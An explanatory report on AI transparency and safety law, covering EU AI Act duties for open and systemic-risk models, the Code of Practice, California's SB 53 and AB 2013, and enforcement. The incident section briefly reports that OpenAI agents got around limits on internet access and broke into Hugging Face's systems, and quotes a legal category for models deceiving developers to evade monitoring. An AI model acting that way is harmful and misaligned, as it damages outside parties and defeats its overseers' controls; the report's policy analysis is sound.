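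| Duty | Who receives the information | Closed model | Open model that qualifies | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Regulators, on request | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that use the model | Those companies | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for foreign developers | Regulators have a local contact | Yes | No | Yes |
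| Policy on complying with copyright law | No set recipient | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of training content | The public | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk tests, safeguards, security and incident reports | Mainly the AI Office | No | No | Yes |

The developer can keep its training data private and still qualify, so the exemption covers many open-weight models as well as fully open ones.

#### Can the files replace the documents?

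According to BDO, the exemption exists because open-source models can help research and innovation and because their release provides transparency. These reasons have some merit. A company that wants to know how well a model answers medical questions can download it and test it, and its tests may be more relevant than the developer's. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 also filled gaps in Z.ai's reporting. Paperwork is a heavier burden for a university team than for Google. The technical documentation would have gone only to regulators, so the public loses nothing directly and gains a model it can study.

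But the weights cannot replace the part of the technical documentation that covers the developer's own tests. A small business that could have read a description of the model's limits may be unable to test the model properly itself. A developer also gets the exemption for publishing the weights no matter how carefully it tested the model.

The EU's exemption for open developers is easier to justify for the information given to business customers than for the technical documentation. Customers can replace much of the information meant for them by running their own tests, but if a developer never recorded its tests, nobody can reconstruct that record later. Open developers must still cooperate with regulators, but after an accident they may have no documentation to hand over. The EU could require them to keep a short, dated list of their safety tests and results, which would take little time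 and need not be public.

#### Why the exemption stops at systemic risk

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can also place a less heavily trained model in this category if its abilities or impact are similar. A common rule of thumb gives the amount of computing:

calculations ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens.

Training a model takes about six calculations per weight for each token: about two to process the token and four to learn from it. The larger original Apertus model, with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, would have needed about 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is below the limit. A model with as many active weights as Kimi K3, 104 billion, would cross the limit after about 16 trillion tokens.

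A dangerous model remains just as dangerous after its weights are published, and publication rules out remedies such as a recall. The case for a documented safety assessment before release is therefore at least as strong for such a model as for a closed one. The computing limit is crude, because developers keep getting more ability from the same amount of computing. The Commission can add models below the limit, which helps, but it must first learn about their abilities, which open developers have no duty to document.

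### Safety reports in the EU

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the developer of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it, including by red-teaming, and document that red-teaming. It must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Code of Practice turns these duties into two documents for the AI Office:

- The Safety and Security Framework describes how the developer assesses risk in general, what precautions it takes, and which levels of risk it will accept.
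- The Safety and Security Model Report applies the framework to one model and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. It includes any available reports by outside evaluators.

Signatories must cover at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. They set their own limits, but these must be measurable, based on the model's capabilities and fixed in advance. They may release a model only if every risk falls within these limits. A regulator that holds the framework can check whether the developer changed the limits after seeing the results, which is some of what a cryptographic commitment to a risk threshold would achieve. A developer can still choose lax limits at the start.

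The Code also requires a developer to have independent evaluators test its model, unless it cannot find a qualified evaluator or shows that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. To show this, the developer needs details such as the other model's architecture, which it can normally get only for its own models and for open ones. One company's open release could therefore help another company avoid outside testing. That is reasonable if the two models are alike, but models with similar benchmark scores may not refuse the same requests.

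These reports cover the accepted risk in much more depth than most public documents. But signatories have to publish summaries only if the model may be riskier than comparable models already on the EU market, and only as much as is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. A customer therefore usually has to trust that the AI Office has read the report and would object to a bad one.

By January 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM had signed the Code, the EU's standard way for developers to document risks and mitigations. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta had declined to sign, and DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed. Of the open developers in the 2025 Transparency Index, these three disclosed the least about risks and mitigations. Developers that don't sign the Code must still obey the Act and prove their compliance in some other way.

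### Safety disclosures in California

AB 2013 covers only data. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It applies to "frontier" models, whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. That threshold is ten times the EU's, and the example model with 104 billion active weights would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach it. Many models that the EU treats as posing systemic risk may so fall outside the California law.

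SB 53 places most of its duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Document | Deadline | Who receives it | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (large developers) | Review every year; publish important changes, with reasons, within 30 days | The public | Risk thresholds, safeguards, use of outside evaluators, internal governance |
| Transparency report (all frontier developers) | By the time of release | The public | Intended uses and restrictions; from large developers, also summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
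| Summary of risks from internal use (large developers) | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Assessments of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models |
| Incident report (all frontier developers) | 15 days after discovery | The same office, in confidence | The date, a short description, and whether internal use was involved |

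Under SB 53, a system card can serve as the transparency report. The law therefore prohibits reporting delays like those with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 in 2025 for the models it covers. Open-weight developers are not exempt, because the law counts making a model available for others to copy or modify as a release.

SB 53 also gives readers more reason to believe a system card. Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If they redact anything, they must keep the full text for five years, so investigators may later be able to compare the two versions. But fear of liability may make the companies' lawyers prefer vaguer wording.

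Large developers must follow their own frameworks, which makes a published promise enforceable. But they can weaken the promise if they publish the change and a reason for it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company in this group, so bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent.

The framework must describe how a company reviews risks when it decides to release a model or to use one extensively in-house. The company does not have to name the person who approved a particular release or record any objections. Neither California law requires an ethics review or information about annotators' pay.

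SB 53 covers internal deployment, which developers rarely describe in public. Developers send their summaries to emergency-preparedness officials, and the law exempts the summaries from public-records requests. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether a summary was thorough or whether anyone acted on it.

Employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents can report dangers to the attorney general, and their employers may not punish them for it. From 2027 the attorney general must publish anonymised information about these reports every year. The public will then know roughly how often staff report dangers, but not which companies they work for.

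#### What counts as an incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in the reporting rules. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to the attack. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, earlier proposed a broader bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. Wiener considers the narrower approach a mistake.

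The law's definition helps to explain the gap. An incident counts if it involves one of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

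OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, but there is no sign that they injured anyone or caused catastrophic damage. The last category is the most plausible fit, since the agents got around limits on internet access, but a regulator would have to show that they deceived OpenAI and that the episode revealed a greater risk of catastrophe. A rule that covered any unauthorised access to outsiders' computers would be simpler to apply and would have included this case.

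### Enforcement and later measures

California opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company and does not present it as enforcement of SB 53. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing the information (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). The state sued the company in November.

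Investigators can demand records that no publication rule covers, including emails about who knew of a danger and who decided to continue. An investigation is therefore the most direct way to answer the fourth governance question. But investigations normally start after something has gone wrong, and the public may see the evidence only if it comes out in court.

AB 2013 has no penalty of its own. Popular AI reports that a legislative analysis named California's Unfair Competition Law as the likely means of enforcement, and that the state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor compliance. In March xAI complained that California had still not said whether it planned to take action, according to Law360. Developers therefore have little guidance on how vague a summary can be before the state objects.

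SB 53 also does not require audits. A July 2025 California Assembly committee analysis describes a draft that would have required yearly third-party audits, but only from 2030, so that the new auditing industry had time to grow. The Legislature left this requirement out of the final law, which another Assembly analysis calls "very light-touch". If California investigates a company, it can check whether the company followed its own framework, but nobody has to check this regularly.

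New York has passed the RAISE Act and Illinois has passed SB 315, both of which regulate frontier developers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups them with California's SB 53 as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Federal law could override these state laws, and SB 53 does not apply where that happens. In 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety.

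The federal government has so far preferred a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed an accord with Trump at the White House. CBS News describes it as a statement of principles under which the companies promise "robust internal controls". According to the Associated Press, it also covers an external auditor and a board committee, so it goes further than SB 53 on audits. But a company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty, whereas California can sue a developer that ignores its own safety framework.
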